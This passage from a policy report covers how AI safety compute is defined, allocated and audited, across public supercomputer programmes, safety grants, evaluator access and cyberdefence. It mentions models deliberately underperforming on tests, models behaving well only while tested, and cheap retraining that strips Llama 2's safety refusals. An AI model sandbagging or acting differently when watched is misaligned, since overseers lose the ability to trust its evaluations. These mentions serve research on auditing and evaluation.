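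**Training on human feedback.** People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This makes the model safer if the raters reward refusals to help build weapons, and more capable if they reward correct computer code. One training run may do both. The rules differ more on this project than on any other in the table. Dean and Larsen place such mixed work entirely in the capability category, while a scheme based on topics or aims would accept the whole run if the applicant presented it as alignment.

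A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could, for example, break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. Safety funders pay for this work. The American funder Open Philanthropy supported benchmarks that evaluators have used on frontier models before release, and it has called for more demanding tests of AI agents. British and American government institutes used the benchmarks LAB-Bench and Cybench, along with tasks from the evaluation group METR, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

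Developers can also use hard tests of what agents can do to build better agents, by training a model on similar tasks. Some evaluations require such training. A company might make its model deliberately underperform on tests of AI research, and the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could expose this by training the model further on AI research tasks. This is a safety measure, but a developer could use the same procedure to make a model better at AI research. An auditor would have to check whether the developer deletes the trained model after the test, which limits the spillover, or keeps it for internal research, which turns the evaluation into capability work.

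Misuse classifiers, which screen customers' requests, do little to make the main model more capable, so the dispute is about whether running them counts as research. Dean and Larsen's example of a company's disclosure lists classifiers separately from non-capabilities research, with each taking 4 per cent of compute. Adding the two would double the company's apparent safety share without any extra research. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, treats better monitoring as safety research. Developing a new classifier fits most definitions of research, but using it to screen requests is closer to routine operation.

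A developer might run thousands of copies of its best model to propose and test alignment methods. The purpose is safety, but building the agents is capability research, since an agent that can run alignment experiments can probably run others. Even existing agents might discover a better training method while working on alignment. EconoTimes reported Anthropic's estimate that, in one July week, AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of its research compute and safety used 6 per cent. Compute used by agents working on safety could be included in both figures, so adding them might count the same GPU-hours twice.

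A strict rule could hold back safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capability research has clearer feedback and relies more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast comes from about a week's thought and a very uncertain model. If it is right, counting agent-run alignment research as capability research would make it harder for safety research to catch up. The AI Futures Project faces the same choice in a proposal to let only older models do AI research. It would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

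### Who decides

In grant schemes, the organisation giving away the compute usually decides what counts as safety research. Thinking Machines reviews proposals itself. UK AISI has expert advisers who guide the Alignment Project's research focus, including academics and the head of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. A company that backs a fund has an interest in what the fund treats as alignment, although outside advisers make it harder for any one backer to decide this.

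A developer makes the first classification of its own compute because it has the records. Dean and Larsen propose that it use a mix of AI and human classifiers, and that an outside auditor then verify the totals as part of the company's regular disclosure. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, so they could question how research is labeled as well as check how the percentages were calculated.

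The AI Futures Project would rather avoid defining safety research, and would instead require companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum share of compute for safety would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capability research, and would rise if the results were good.

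Publication may lead a developer to keep its best code and methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the safety research less relevant to its real models. It also makes any capability gains available to every other developer. The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative in which auditors confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights from it. Regulators would then adjust the minimum to reflect that estimate. This approach judges the research by its effects after it is done, when there are at least some results to examine.

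Few of these schemes cover appeals in much detail. In the AI Futures Project's plan, safety researchers could ask the auditors, case by case, for permission to withhold more of their code or results. That procedure covers only secrecy, so a researcher whose project an auditor had classed as capability research would need a different one, ideally with a reviewer who had not made the original decision. The reviewer would also have to decide quickly, because a project delayed for months may start too late to study the intended model.

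### Relabelling

If labeling work as safety research brings more compute, people have a reason to relabel existing work. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research takes 64 per cent of the company's compute and non-capabilities research takes 4 per cent. Reclassifying one-sixteenth of the capability research as non-capabilities research would double the reported amount of non-capabilities research. Lifland lists tricking auditors into accepting a false allocation as one of the basic ways to defeat any limit on AI development.

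Dean and Larsen warn that a company can misclassify research "without explicit deception" when it optimises for the number it has to report. A manager with a safety quota might classify every doubtful case as safety research, and each choice could be defensible on its own. Staff might also add a small safety test to a large training run and report the whole run as safety research.

As a check, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a fraction *m* of that compute is mislabelled, the chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project is about

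1 − (1 − *m*)^30.

The chance that a disclosure includes a mislabelled project is 96 per cent if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled and 45 per cent if a fiftieth is. Repeated disclosures would raise this chance. But a reader also has to recognise the mislabelled project from a description written by someone at the company.

Outside applicants can relabel too. A university group short of chips might present its work on making image recognition more reliable as safety research, and could argue for this under a fallback clause like CAIS's. Sometimes the group changes its experiments to qualify, for example by adding a test for dangerous failures. If it would have run the same experiments anyway, the funder has supported ordinary machine-learning research. To check, a reviewer can ask which experiments the applicant added or changed because of the safety aim.

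## Merit review of national supercomputer time as a model

Most national laboratories allocate supercomputer time by merit review, in which experts score competing proposals and the highest-ranked ones get the time. A well-established example is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), which allocates up to 60 per cent of the time on two US Department of Energy supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne. INCITE gives no preference to AI safety, but a government could adapt the procedure to supply safety researchers with public compute.

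### One application to INCITE

Suppose a university team wants to train a series of increasingly large language models to find out when they begin to deceive their testers. INCITE's call for 2027 awards opened on 8 April 2026 and closed on 15 June. Universities, national laboratories, companies and government agencies in any country could apply, regardless of who funded their research. INCITE expects to award between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours per machine. A node is one of the linked computers in a supercomputer. Each Frontier node has four graphics chips (GPUs), so 500,000 node-hours there is 2 million GPU-hours. The team asks for 800,000 node-hours on Aurora, close to the median award for 2026.

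The main document is a narrative of up to 15 pages. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* requires it to explain why the research matters, connect each planned run to a milestone, and show that the code works well on thousands of chips. The team can show this by measuring how much faster a fixed problem runs as nodes are added (strong scaling), or whether the running time holds steady when the problem size and the number of nodes grow in proportion (weak scaling). The team therefore needs to have run its training code on Aurora or a similar machine before it applies. If it hasn't, it can ask for a small start-up allocation from the 10 per cent of time that the directors of the two computing centres control.

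Proposals then go through two reviews, one of technical readiness and one of scientific merit. In the technical assessment, specialists use the scaling data to check whether the code is ready for the machine. A project with a good technical assessment still needs scientific merit to win an award. INCITE (2024) allows a promising project that isn't ready to receive start-up time and apply again.

The scientific review has more influence. One primary and two secondary reviewers read each proposal, and a panel from the same broad discipline meets to rate and rank the proposals. A separate panel on data and AI may also assess a project like this one. The questionnaire that INCITE (2026) gives reviewers covers the importance and originality of the research, its methods, the team, and whether the request for compute is reasonable. It has no question about whether a project would make AI safer or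 more dangerous. The team could make its safety case under "broader impact", but reviewers would be free to decide how much weight to give it.

A committee of centre directors and senior managers makes the awards, subject to the department's approval. It starts from the panels' rankings and often reduces requests so that more projects fit. Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026), in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, give the results for 2026:

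| Machine | Node-hours requested | Node-hours awarded | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 82 million | 37 million | 700,000 |
| Aurora | 53 million | 29.3 million | 780,000 |
| Polaris (not offered for 2027) | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | 150,000 |

INCITE accepted 75 of the 142 proposals it received. It renewed 19 of the 20 existing projects that applied and accepted 56 of the 122 new proposals, or 46 per cent, compared with a quarter to a third of new proposals historically. Reviewers rated 88 per cent of all proposals, about 125, as meritorious, so about 50 meritorious proposals received no award. With so many close competitors, a small change in the scoring could change which proposals win.

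If the committee turns the team down, the team can appeal only over a procedural or clerical error. INCITE does not reconsider scientific merit on appeal.

If the team wins, it hears in November and can start on 1 February 2027. Its jobs then wait in a queue with other users' jobs. ALCF's *Queue Scheduling*, from the Argonne centre that runs Aurora, describes a weekly priority boost for large jobs. INCITE keeps no hours in reserve, so a team that runs out can continue only at reduced priority, unless another programme has hours to spare. ALCF's *Quarterly and Year-End Reporting* requires a progress report every quarter and a final one.

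A team that uses its award too slowly may lose part of it. Under ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, the centre can take back up to half of the unused balance if a project has used less than a third of its hours by 1 September. If our team has used 240,000 of its 800,000 node-hours by then, it has 560,000 left and could lose up to 280,000. The centre decides case by case, after talking to the team. This rule keeps an expensive machine in use, but it could hurt safety researchers who are waiting for a particular open model to be released before they begin.

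### Faster and smaller awards

Britain's AI Research Resource allocates compute much faster. Its 2026 *AI open access call* offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of what the machine can supply in a year. Applications closed on 17 July and the earliest projects could start on 24 August, 38 days later.

Part of the speed comes from distributed peer review, in which each applicant scores up to five other proposals from one to five stars. According to the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, anyone who misses the deadline or gives consistently poor, unsubstantiated scores has their own application rejected. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funder that runs the scheme, then sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets compute first, with a partial lottery if there isn't enough, and a lottery can distribute what remains among the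 middle tier. Distributed review saves the organisers the time it takes to recruit a panel, but fusion physicists and materials scientists may end up reviewing a safety proposal.

UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes Britain's Gateway route for smaller projects. Programme staff do a light review and award compute every fortnight.

| | INCITE | UK open access call | UK Gateway route |
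|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Any country, any sector | UK researchers and AI developers | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations |
| Usual award | 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours |
| Length | 1 to 3 years | 6 or 12 months | 3 months |
| Wait before access | About 7½ months after the deadline | From 38 days after the deadline | About a month after applying |
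| Reviewers | Invited experts and technical specialists | Other applicants | Programme staff |

The American and British programmes also leave different amounts of room for government priorities. On Frontier and Aurora, the directors allocate 10 per cent of the time at their discretion, and 30 per cent goes to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC). insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) describes ALCC as a programme for projects of interest to the department. If the department declared AI safety one of its interests, it could support safety projects through ALCC without changing INCITE. Britain applies its priorities within the call, by making fit with a list of favoured subjects one of the criteria. UKRI can also pause any user's access for urgent national needs.

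The NAIRR pilot serves American researchers and educators, mostly at universities and nonprofits. Applicants choose from a catalogue of machines and cloud services, so the size of an award depends on the resource. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme, allocates only the EU's share of each machine's time, and the host countries allocate the rest. Its peer-reviewed calls for very large projects take months. In 2025 it added faster routes for companies working on AI, including one that offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours with a decision in days.

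### Calls that named safety or trustworthiness

The first NAIRR pilot call, which the US National Science Foundation opened in January 2024, is the clearest case of a public programme making safety its theme. It invited research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including work on testing and validating AI systems, making models easier to interpret, protecting them against attack, and assuring that they obey safety guarantees. In May the foundation and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects, whose subjects ranged from AI safety and deepfake detection to medical diagnosis, environmental protection and materials engineering. "Trustworthy" was broad enough to cover a more reliable diagnostic tool as well as research on what advanced models might do, and later NAIRR calls were broader still.

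Other programmes have focused less on AI safety. EuroHPC's 2024 call for AI projects asked for ethical AI but focused particularly on large general-purpose models. The example topics for Britain's Gateway route include resistance to adversarial attacks, clear explanations of a system's decisions and the detection of bias. Britain's larger open access call names six priority areas, including fusion, medical research and quantum technology, but not AI safety. Its scoring criteria include "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations", but these concern how a team manages the ethics of its own project. An earlier British call, the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, gave priority to defence and national security, which could include some defensive uses of AI.

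INCITE's awards show why a project's title is a poor guide to whether it is AI safety research. In 2025, according to Argonne National Laboratory, one project received 780,000 node-hours on Frontier for "trustworthy" AI modelling of molten salts. The project is chemistry research, and "trustworthy" refers to the accuracy of the predictions. None of the ten 2026 projects that INCITE (2025) highlighted is about AI safety, though several build or use AI models for science. One of these received a million node-hours on Aurora for foundation models of materials, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks.

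### Three ways to favour safety proposals

A programme could make safety a scoring criterion, send safety proposals to a separate panel, or reserve some of its hours for them. A made-up round of five proposals shows how the results would differ. Each proposal is for 1 million node-hours and the programme has 3 million, so it can fund three. The scores are out of ten.

| Proposal | Scientific merit | Relevance to AI safety |
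|---|---|---|
| Fusion simulation | 9.2 | 0 |
| Protein-design model | 8.8 | 1 |
| Materials model | 8.5 | 1 |
| Interpretability of large open models | 8.1 | 9 |
| Chatbot robustness tests | 6.0 | 10 |

On merit alone, the first three win. With a safety criterion of weight *w*, each proposal's total is

(1 − *w*) × merit + *w* × safety relevance.

The interpretability project overtakes the materials model once the weight *w* reaches about 5 per cent. At 10 per cent it has 8.19 points, behind fusion on 8.28 and ahead of proteins on 8.02. At 25 per cent the weak robustness project also wins, with 7.0 points to fusion's 6.9, and the protein model drops out. A small weight therefore decides close contests in favour of safety projects, but a large one allows a project to win on relevance even if the research is poor.

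A safety criterion also rewards every applicant for sounding relevant. If the materials team persuades reviewers that its work on "trustworthy" models deserves a 5 for safety, its total rises from 7.75 to 8.15 at a 10 per cent weight. It then takes the protein team's place, although it has lower merit and its experiments have not changed.

A separate panel changes who judges the research but gives safety no extra weight. Specialists might see that the interpretability method is better than general reviewers thought and raise its merit score. It wins if they raise the score to 9.0, but at 8.3 it still loses to the materials model. Scores from different panels are also hard to compare, because a panel that wants its own field to do well can mark generously. INCITE's awards committee already has this problem when it compares fusion with biology.

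With a reserved fraction, safety proposals compete only against each other for part of the compute. If the programme reserves 1 million of its 3 million hours, the interpretability project gets them, and fusion and proteins get the rest. The 10 per cent criterion gives the same result, but the two rules give different results in a year with few good safety proposals. Suppose the interpretability team doesn't apply. Under the criterion, fusion, proteins and materials would get time, while under the reserve, the robustness tests would replace materials. A minimum merit score of 7 for reserved hours would prevent this if unused hours returned to the general competition.

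INCITE already has a reserve of this type. Since 2022 it has committed 10 per cent of its time to researchers within ten years of their doctorates. The panels judge those proposals on merit alone, and the management committee then considers the meritorious ones separately. Berrill and colleagues report that 37 early-career researchers applied for 2026 and 13 received awards, which made up 16 per cent of the hours. The 10 per cent is therefore a minimum, and it may have had little effect that year because the group might have received more than that without it. In Britain, UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* offers dedicated compute to the holders of one fellowship, and a safety grant could include hours in the same way.

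A reserve with a minimum score and a specialist panel would probably work best for safety research. The government would know in advance how much compute it was setting aside, weak projects would not get it automatically, and a materials team would gain nothing by adding a paragraph about safety unless it convinced the specialists that its project belonged in their field. Reserving ten per cent of INCITE's 2026 awards on Frontier would set aside 3.7 million node-hours, enough to run about 1,700 of its graphics chips all year, though each is slower than an H100. Ten per cent of Britain's open access call would be 800,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about 90 chips for a year.

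Britain could reserve a share of supercomputer time for AI safety research with little change to its procedure. UKRI already divides applicants into review pools, so that nobody's scores affect the ranking of their own proposal, and gives each pool its own budget. If it put safety applicants into one or more pools of their own, they would have both specialist reviewers and a reserved share.

### Poor fits for safety research

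A team that applied to INCITE when the 2027 call opened would wait almost ten months to start. By then, the models it planned to study could be well behind the frontier. Start-up allocations are available all year but provide only thousands of node-hours. The British calls show that a public programme can award hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours within weeks.

The plan is also hard to change later. INCITE tracks projects against their milestones and has refused some renewals because the work had moved away from the original proposal. This suits a simulation whose stages the team knows in advance. A safety team that finds unexpected behaviour in a model may need to drop its remaining milestones to investigate.

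INCITE generally wants runs that use about 20 per cent or more of some major part of a machine, such as its processors or memory. On Frontier, 20 per cent of the processors means nearly 8,000 graphics chips, whereas the Center for AI Safety's entire cluster has 80. Many interpretability experiments need only a few chips, and researchers look at the result of one before they design the next. INCITE accepts large collections of small runs if a team needs the results quickly and has software to manage them, but it tells applicants to expect a refusal if a smaller machine could do the work in reasonable time. It makes an exception for computer-science projects that briefly need much of a machine, which might help a team testing a monitoring method on a very large model. For most other safety work, the Gateway route is closer to the right size, with 10,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 80 chips for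 about five days.

Compute programmes often favour universities, although INCITE has no rule favouring them. In Britain's open access call, the leader of an academic project must be an employee at lecturer level or equivalent, and every leader needs a contract or other substantial relationship with an organisation. An independent safety researcher living on short grants may not qualify. Non-academic organisations must also pay part of the cost. For a small organisation doing a feasibility study, the donated compute can make up at most 70 per cent of the project's value, so £700,000 of compute requires at least £300,000 of other spending. The Gateway route relaxes the seniority rule and accepts research software engineers as leaders, but keeps the cost-sharing.

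Supercomputer time does not come with a frontier model. Researchers can study models that anyone may download, or train their own. An Argonne team, for example, used 770,000 node-hours on Aurora for AuroraGPT, a foundation model for science. The NAIRR pilot offers credits for commercial models, but these are useful only for testing a model's answers. Developers would probably not put their best models on a shared public machine. The centres that run Frontier and Aurora say they cannot guarantee zero risk to the information they store, and they prohibit classified information and information about developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Those rules could keep some of the most important dangerous-capability evaluations, such as those for biological weapons, off these machines.

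## Dedicated compute and priority access for outside researchers and evaluators

A safety team that applies to a general supercomputing programme competes with fusion physicists and may wait months for an answer. Some funders instead reserve compute for safety research or include it in a safety grant. This works well for researchers who study models that anyone can download. Evaluators, who test what a developer's newest models can do, also need access to those models, and only the developer can supply it.

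### Forms of support

| Form | Example | What a researcher can do | What it doesn't provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved cluster | The Center for AI Safety's chips | Run, retrain and look inside open models at any time of year | Newer or additional chips when a project needs them |
| Reserved part of a public machine | British supercomputer time for holders of one fellowship | Use hundreds of chips together for a short period | Frontier models |
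| Cloud credits | Alignment Project grants | Choose the type and number of chips for each experiment | A guarantee that chips will be free |
| Credits for a developer's models | The American NAIRR pilot | Test the answers of commercial models | A view of the model's inner workings |
| A place ahead in the queue | The weekly boost for large jobs at Argonne | Get results sooner | Extra hours |

A cloud credit is a prepaid balance from which the cloud company deducts the price of each hour of computing. With credits, a researcher can rent eight chips one week and 200 the next, which a fixed cluster of 80 would not allow. A credit's value depends on the price the company charges against it. At mid-October prices, a $100,000 credit would buy about 28,000 H100-hours at the median advertised rate, while $100,000 in cash could buy about 36,000 at the price customers actually paid.

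Some safety methods need only credits for a developer's models, not a compute cluster. *How to Catch an AI Liar*, which the Center for AI Safety supported, describes a lie detector that uses only a model's answers to a fixed set of unrelated questions, asked after a suspected lie.

Fellowships combine compute with a salary. Anthropic's safety fellowship provides roughly $60,000 of compute per fellow over four months, according to Granted, a website that lists grants. At November's price of $2.95 an hour, that would rent about seven H100s for the whole fellowship. Seven chips are enough for one person to do a lot of interpretability work, but too few to train a large model from scratch.

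### The Center for AI Safety cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lends its 80 A100 chips free of charge, and its staff help users run large models. More than 150 researchers use the cluster, according to *CAIS Compute Cluster*. If they shared the chips equally and kept them busy, each would have about 4,700 GPU-hours a year. One three-month award from Britain's Gateway route can provide more than twice as many GPU-hours, on faster chips.

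The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has become more selective about who can use its compute cluster as pressure on the cluster's capacity has grown. When the cluster had 256 chips, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* told applicants that places were primarily for professors because capacity was limited, although others could apply. In 2025 new outside applicants needed a Schmidt Sciences grant, and CAIS now accepts no new outside applications. The 16 collaborators it names are all professors, most at American universities. Choosing professors lets a small organisation vet one person and reach a whole research group, but it leaves out independent researchers, who have the fewest alternatives.

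The cluster has supported about 100 papers, which other researchers have cited more than 2,500 times. Many are about attacking or defending models. *HarmBench* provides a standard way to compare attacks, and *The WMDP Benchmark* tests methods for removing knowledge that could help someone cause harm. The *MACHIAVELLI* benchmark measures whether AI systems deceive or seek power in complex environments. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, is an author of at least seven of the listed papers, so the cluster also supports research by CAIS, which owns it.

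Other papers on the list are less related to safety. *WebArena* is a realistic set of websites on which researchers build and test autonomous agents, and *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* reports an improvement in model capabilities. The paper count is a poor measure of how much the cluster added, because some of these groups could have run their experiments on university machines.

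The chips' memory limits which models researchers can study. Each A100 in the original cluster had 80 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on two chips. Retraining all the parameters by the usual method takes about 16 bytes each, or 1,120 gigabytes, which requires at least 14 chips. Researchers often avoid this by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. One CAIS-supported team used this method, called LoRA, to undo the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat.

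### Shared infrastructure for interpretability

Interpretability researchers need to read a model's internal activity while it runs, and often to change that activity and observe the effect. Commercial services generally don't allow this, and the largest open models are too big for most university groups to run. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so just loading it would occupy 11 of the CAIS cluster's 80 chips.

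The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers share one copy of a model. The National Science Foundation funds it, and David Bau of Northeastern University, a CAIS collaborator, leads it. A researcher uses a software library called NNsight to write a short program on an ordinary laptop, specifying which parts of the model to read or alter. NDIF's servers run the program as the model processes the researcher's text, then send back only the requested results. The next researcher's program can run on the same loaded model.

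For interpretability research, sharing a running copy of a model probably produces more research per chip than giving each group its own allocation. A researcher may spend an afternoon studying a result that took the model a few seconds to produce, and a private copy would sit idle meanwhile. Sharing is less useful for projects that retrain a model, since each needs its own version. It also depends on developers publishing their models, though a company could offer the same service for a closed model without handing over the weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The company would then have to trust the software to stop users from extracting them.

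### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project pays for people as well as compute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. OpenAI, Microsoft and other backers joined later, and the total rose to £27 million. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000.

Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply. According to *The Alignment Project*, a page on the government's grants website, applicants had six weeks to submit a short expression of interest, and AISI had one week to choose among them. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal, with advice on their research plans from a "research sponsor". AISI planned to announce its decisions by 19 November, ten weeks after the first deadline. This timetable is slower than that of Britain's open access call for supercomputer time but much faster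 than INCITE's.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for alignment funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, team capability and whether anyone could act on the results. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 after expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. About one in 13 applications succeeded, compared with nearly half of new proposals in INCITE's latest round. Demand for alignment funding clearly exceeds supply, though many applicants may have wanted money for salaries more than for compute.

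Successful applicants to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* can now receive cloud credits and credits for developers' models. The project originally offered dedicated compute from Amazon's cloud business, one of its backers. When a research grant includes compute, a team doesn't have to win one competition for staff and another for machines.

The projects need very different amounts of compute. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems, which is largely theoretical work. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, which requires training models. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and they need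 to try it "at meaningful scale". They will also examine whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, capability researchers will want to use a method developed with an alignment grant.

Researchers can't count on a second round. When AISI announced the 60 grants, it expected to reopen applications in the summer. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it plans other academic grants. An alignment team that hires staff and builds its experiments around donated credits needs to know whether the credits will continue, and it can't learn that from a single round.

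### NVIDIA's pledge

NVIDIA announced its $250 million pledge on 13 October 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The company will give researchers time on machines in Britain owned by its cloud partners, which rent out NVIDIA hardware. NVIDIA is therefore paying its own customers for time on its chips, and part of the donation may return to it as sales. In October it had not yet chosen the partners or settled the technical design and commercial terms, Dina reported.

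According to the Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026), the compute is for research on AI agents, and most of it will go to the wider British research community, with the rest going to three recipients. The British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which Oxford leads, works on AI systems that learn, adapt and work alongside people. The Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), under University College London, explores new open-source designs for AI models. Imperial College London will work on safety engineering and robotics.

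BOLD and SOFAIR have missions broader than safety, and work on better designs for AI models would count as capability research under most definitions. NVIDIA says the compute is only for safety and security work, but somebody will have to check this project by project. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reported a week after the announcement that Imperial had given no details of which projects or departments would benefit. If the recipients already run safety experiments on their own machines, the donated compute could also replace that capacity instead of adding to it.

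The larger part, which is for the wider community, could do more good if it reaches people who have no other source of compute. Whoever distributes it will need an application process, and AISI already has one from the Alignment Project, along with a list of over 700 applicants it turned down. Some of those applicants are in Britain, and some of their projects are presumably about agents.

### What evaluators need besides compute

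AISI is an evaluator as well as a funder. It is part of a British government department, has over 100 technical staff, and tells job applicants that it offers substantial computing resources and "priority access to top models". It nearly lost that priority access in the autumn of 2026.

In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The companies did not object, and Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing Politico (2026, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Anthropic had now declined twice within a month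 to submit a model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). Britain's AI minister then said that AISI would keep its pre-release access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same staff and computers throughout those weeks, but it couldn't use them to test a model it had no access to. It could still study open models, but it found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An evaluator with access only to open models would therefore tend to discover a dangerous cyber ability months after a closed model had acquired it.

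The kind of access a developer grants determines which tests an evaluator can run. An evaluator who can only send requests to the finished product may find that the model refuses a dangerous task, but the refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task without its safeguards. To find out, the evaluator needs a version without them or permission to retrain the model. Retraining can take little compute. Another CAIS-supported project, *BadLlama*, spent a few hundred dollars to reduce the rate at which a Llama 2 model refused harmful instructions to below 1 per cent. The experiment was possible because Meta had published the model's weights, and more compute would not have made up for lacking them.

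Access to the weights, or to a service like NDIF for closed models, also lets evaluators test a model's honesty. A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over. Evaluators who can read its internal activity have some chance of noticing this even when its answers don't reveal it. These methods are still unreliable, so their results are evidence but don't settle whether a model is honest.

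Much of the compute for testing a closed model has to come from the developer. Suppose an evaluator has two weeks with an unreleased model and wants it to attempt 200 tasks ten times each, at eight hours per attempt. That is 16,000 hours of work, so about 48 copies must run continuously. These copies run on the developer's chips, so a developer that allows only ten at a time would cut the test to about a fifth of its planned size. The evaluator's own machines can host the simulated networks that the model attacks and analyse the results, but they can't run more copies of the model.

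The American counterpart of AISI, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. It is in a stronger position than AISI because the developers are under American jurisdiction. METR, a California nonprofit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, has no government backing and relies on developers' cooperation for early access. Some developers have given it free use of their models.

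### Whether developers' support compromises independence

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic is among the other backers. A researcher who depends on these companies and expects to apply again might avoid projects that could embarrass them, or describe bad results more gently, even if nobody tells them to.

The Alignment Project's main safeguard is a common fund with a selection process run by AISI. With 16 backers and a separate panel of reviewers, no single company can easily choose the winners. The protection is weaker for companies that apply, because they must accept additional terms from the funding partners. AISI also has reasons to stay on good terms with the backers, since it wants early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

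METR refuses payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free model access and credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious incentive to please developers, but they still control what METR can see and sometimes what it can publish. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. The disclosure let readers take that into account. An evaluator could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance that the developer may remove confidential details but not conclusions.

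NVIDIA has a different conflict of interest. It sells chips to most of the industry, so it has little reason to protect one developer's model from criticism, but it benefits when customers believe that agents are safe to use. The funded research will also use NVIDIA's software for running agents, OpenShell, and its Sentry reference design, so some researchers may find security flaws in their donor's products. Since the terms are still open, British negotiators could ask that researchers be free to publish without NVIDIA's approval and to use other companies' tools, and that an independent panel award the compute.

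These safeguards work better for compute than for model access. A researcher who offends one donor can look for chips elsewhere, at about $3 an hour, but an evaluator who offends a developer cannot get that developer's unreleased model from anyone else. A contract that guarantees evaluators access for several years, whatever they publish, would probably do more for their independence than a larger compute grant.

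## Compute for cyberdefence and biodefence

Security teams, like evaluators, often need a developer's most capable model as well as the compute to run it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving selected defenders both, so that they could fix software before attackers had similar models. The best-known biodefence scheme, set up during the COVID-19 pandemic, supplied supercomputer time instead.

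### Why defenders might need compute first

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find as many as possible, write a patch for each, and get it installed on every affected machine. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its maintainers have a 99 per cent chance of fixing each one, independently of the others. The chance that they fix all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. *The dual use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that an attacker can try the same method on many weak targets, while a defence has to work with each organisation's mix of old software and small teams.

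More compute lets defenders search more code for flaws, and an early start lets them finish repairs before attackers begin looking. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so users who install it late are exposed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warns that the company's Claude Mythos Preview and similar models greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws.

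That warning also contains the main counterargument, which is that the same capacity helps attackers. Defenders often prove that a flaw is real by building a working attack on it. If both sides receive such a model on the same day, the result may be neutral in Bostrom's sense, or worse, because patching is slower than attacking. Defenders do have some advantages, since they usually have the source code, they can scan a program before releasing it, and one patch protects everybody who installs it. A head start is most valuable if attackers' models would later find the same flaws, since defenders will already have removed them.

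By contrast, *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new*, from the American think tank R Street, argues that defenders have always had to find and patch flaws, and that there are better strategies than restricting who can use the leading tools. This reasoning supports helping defenders, but not making others wait for access to those tools.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

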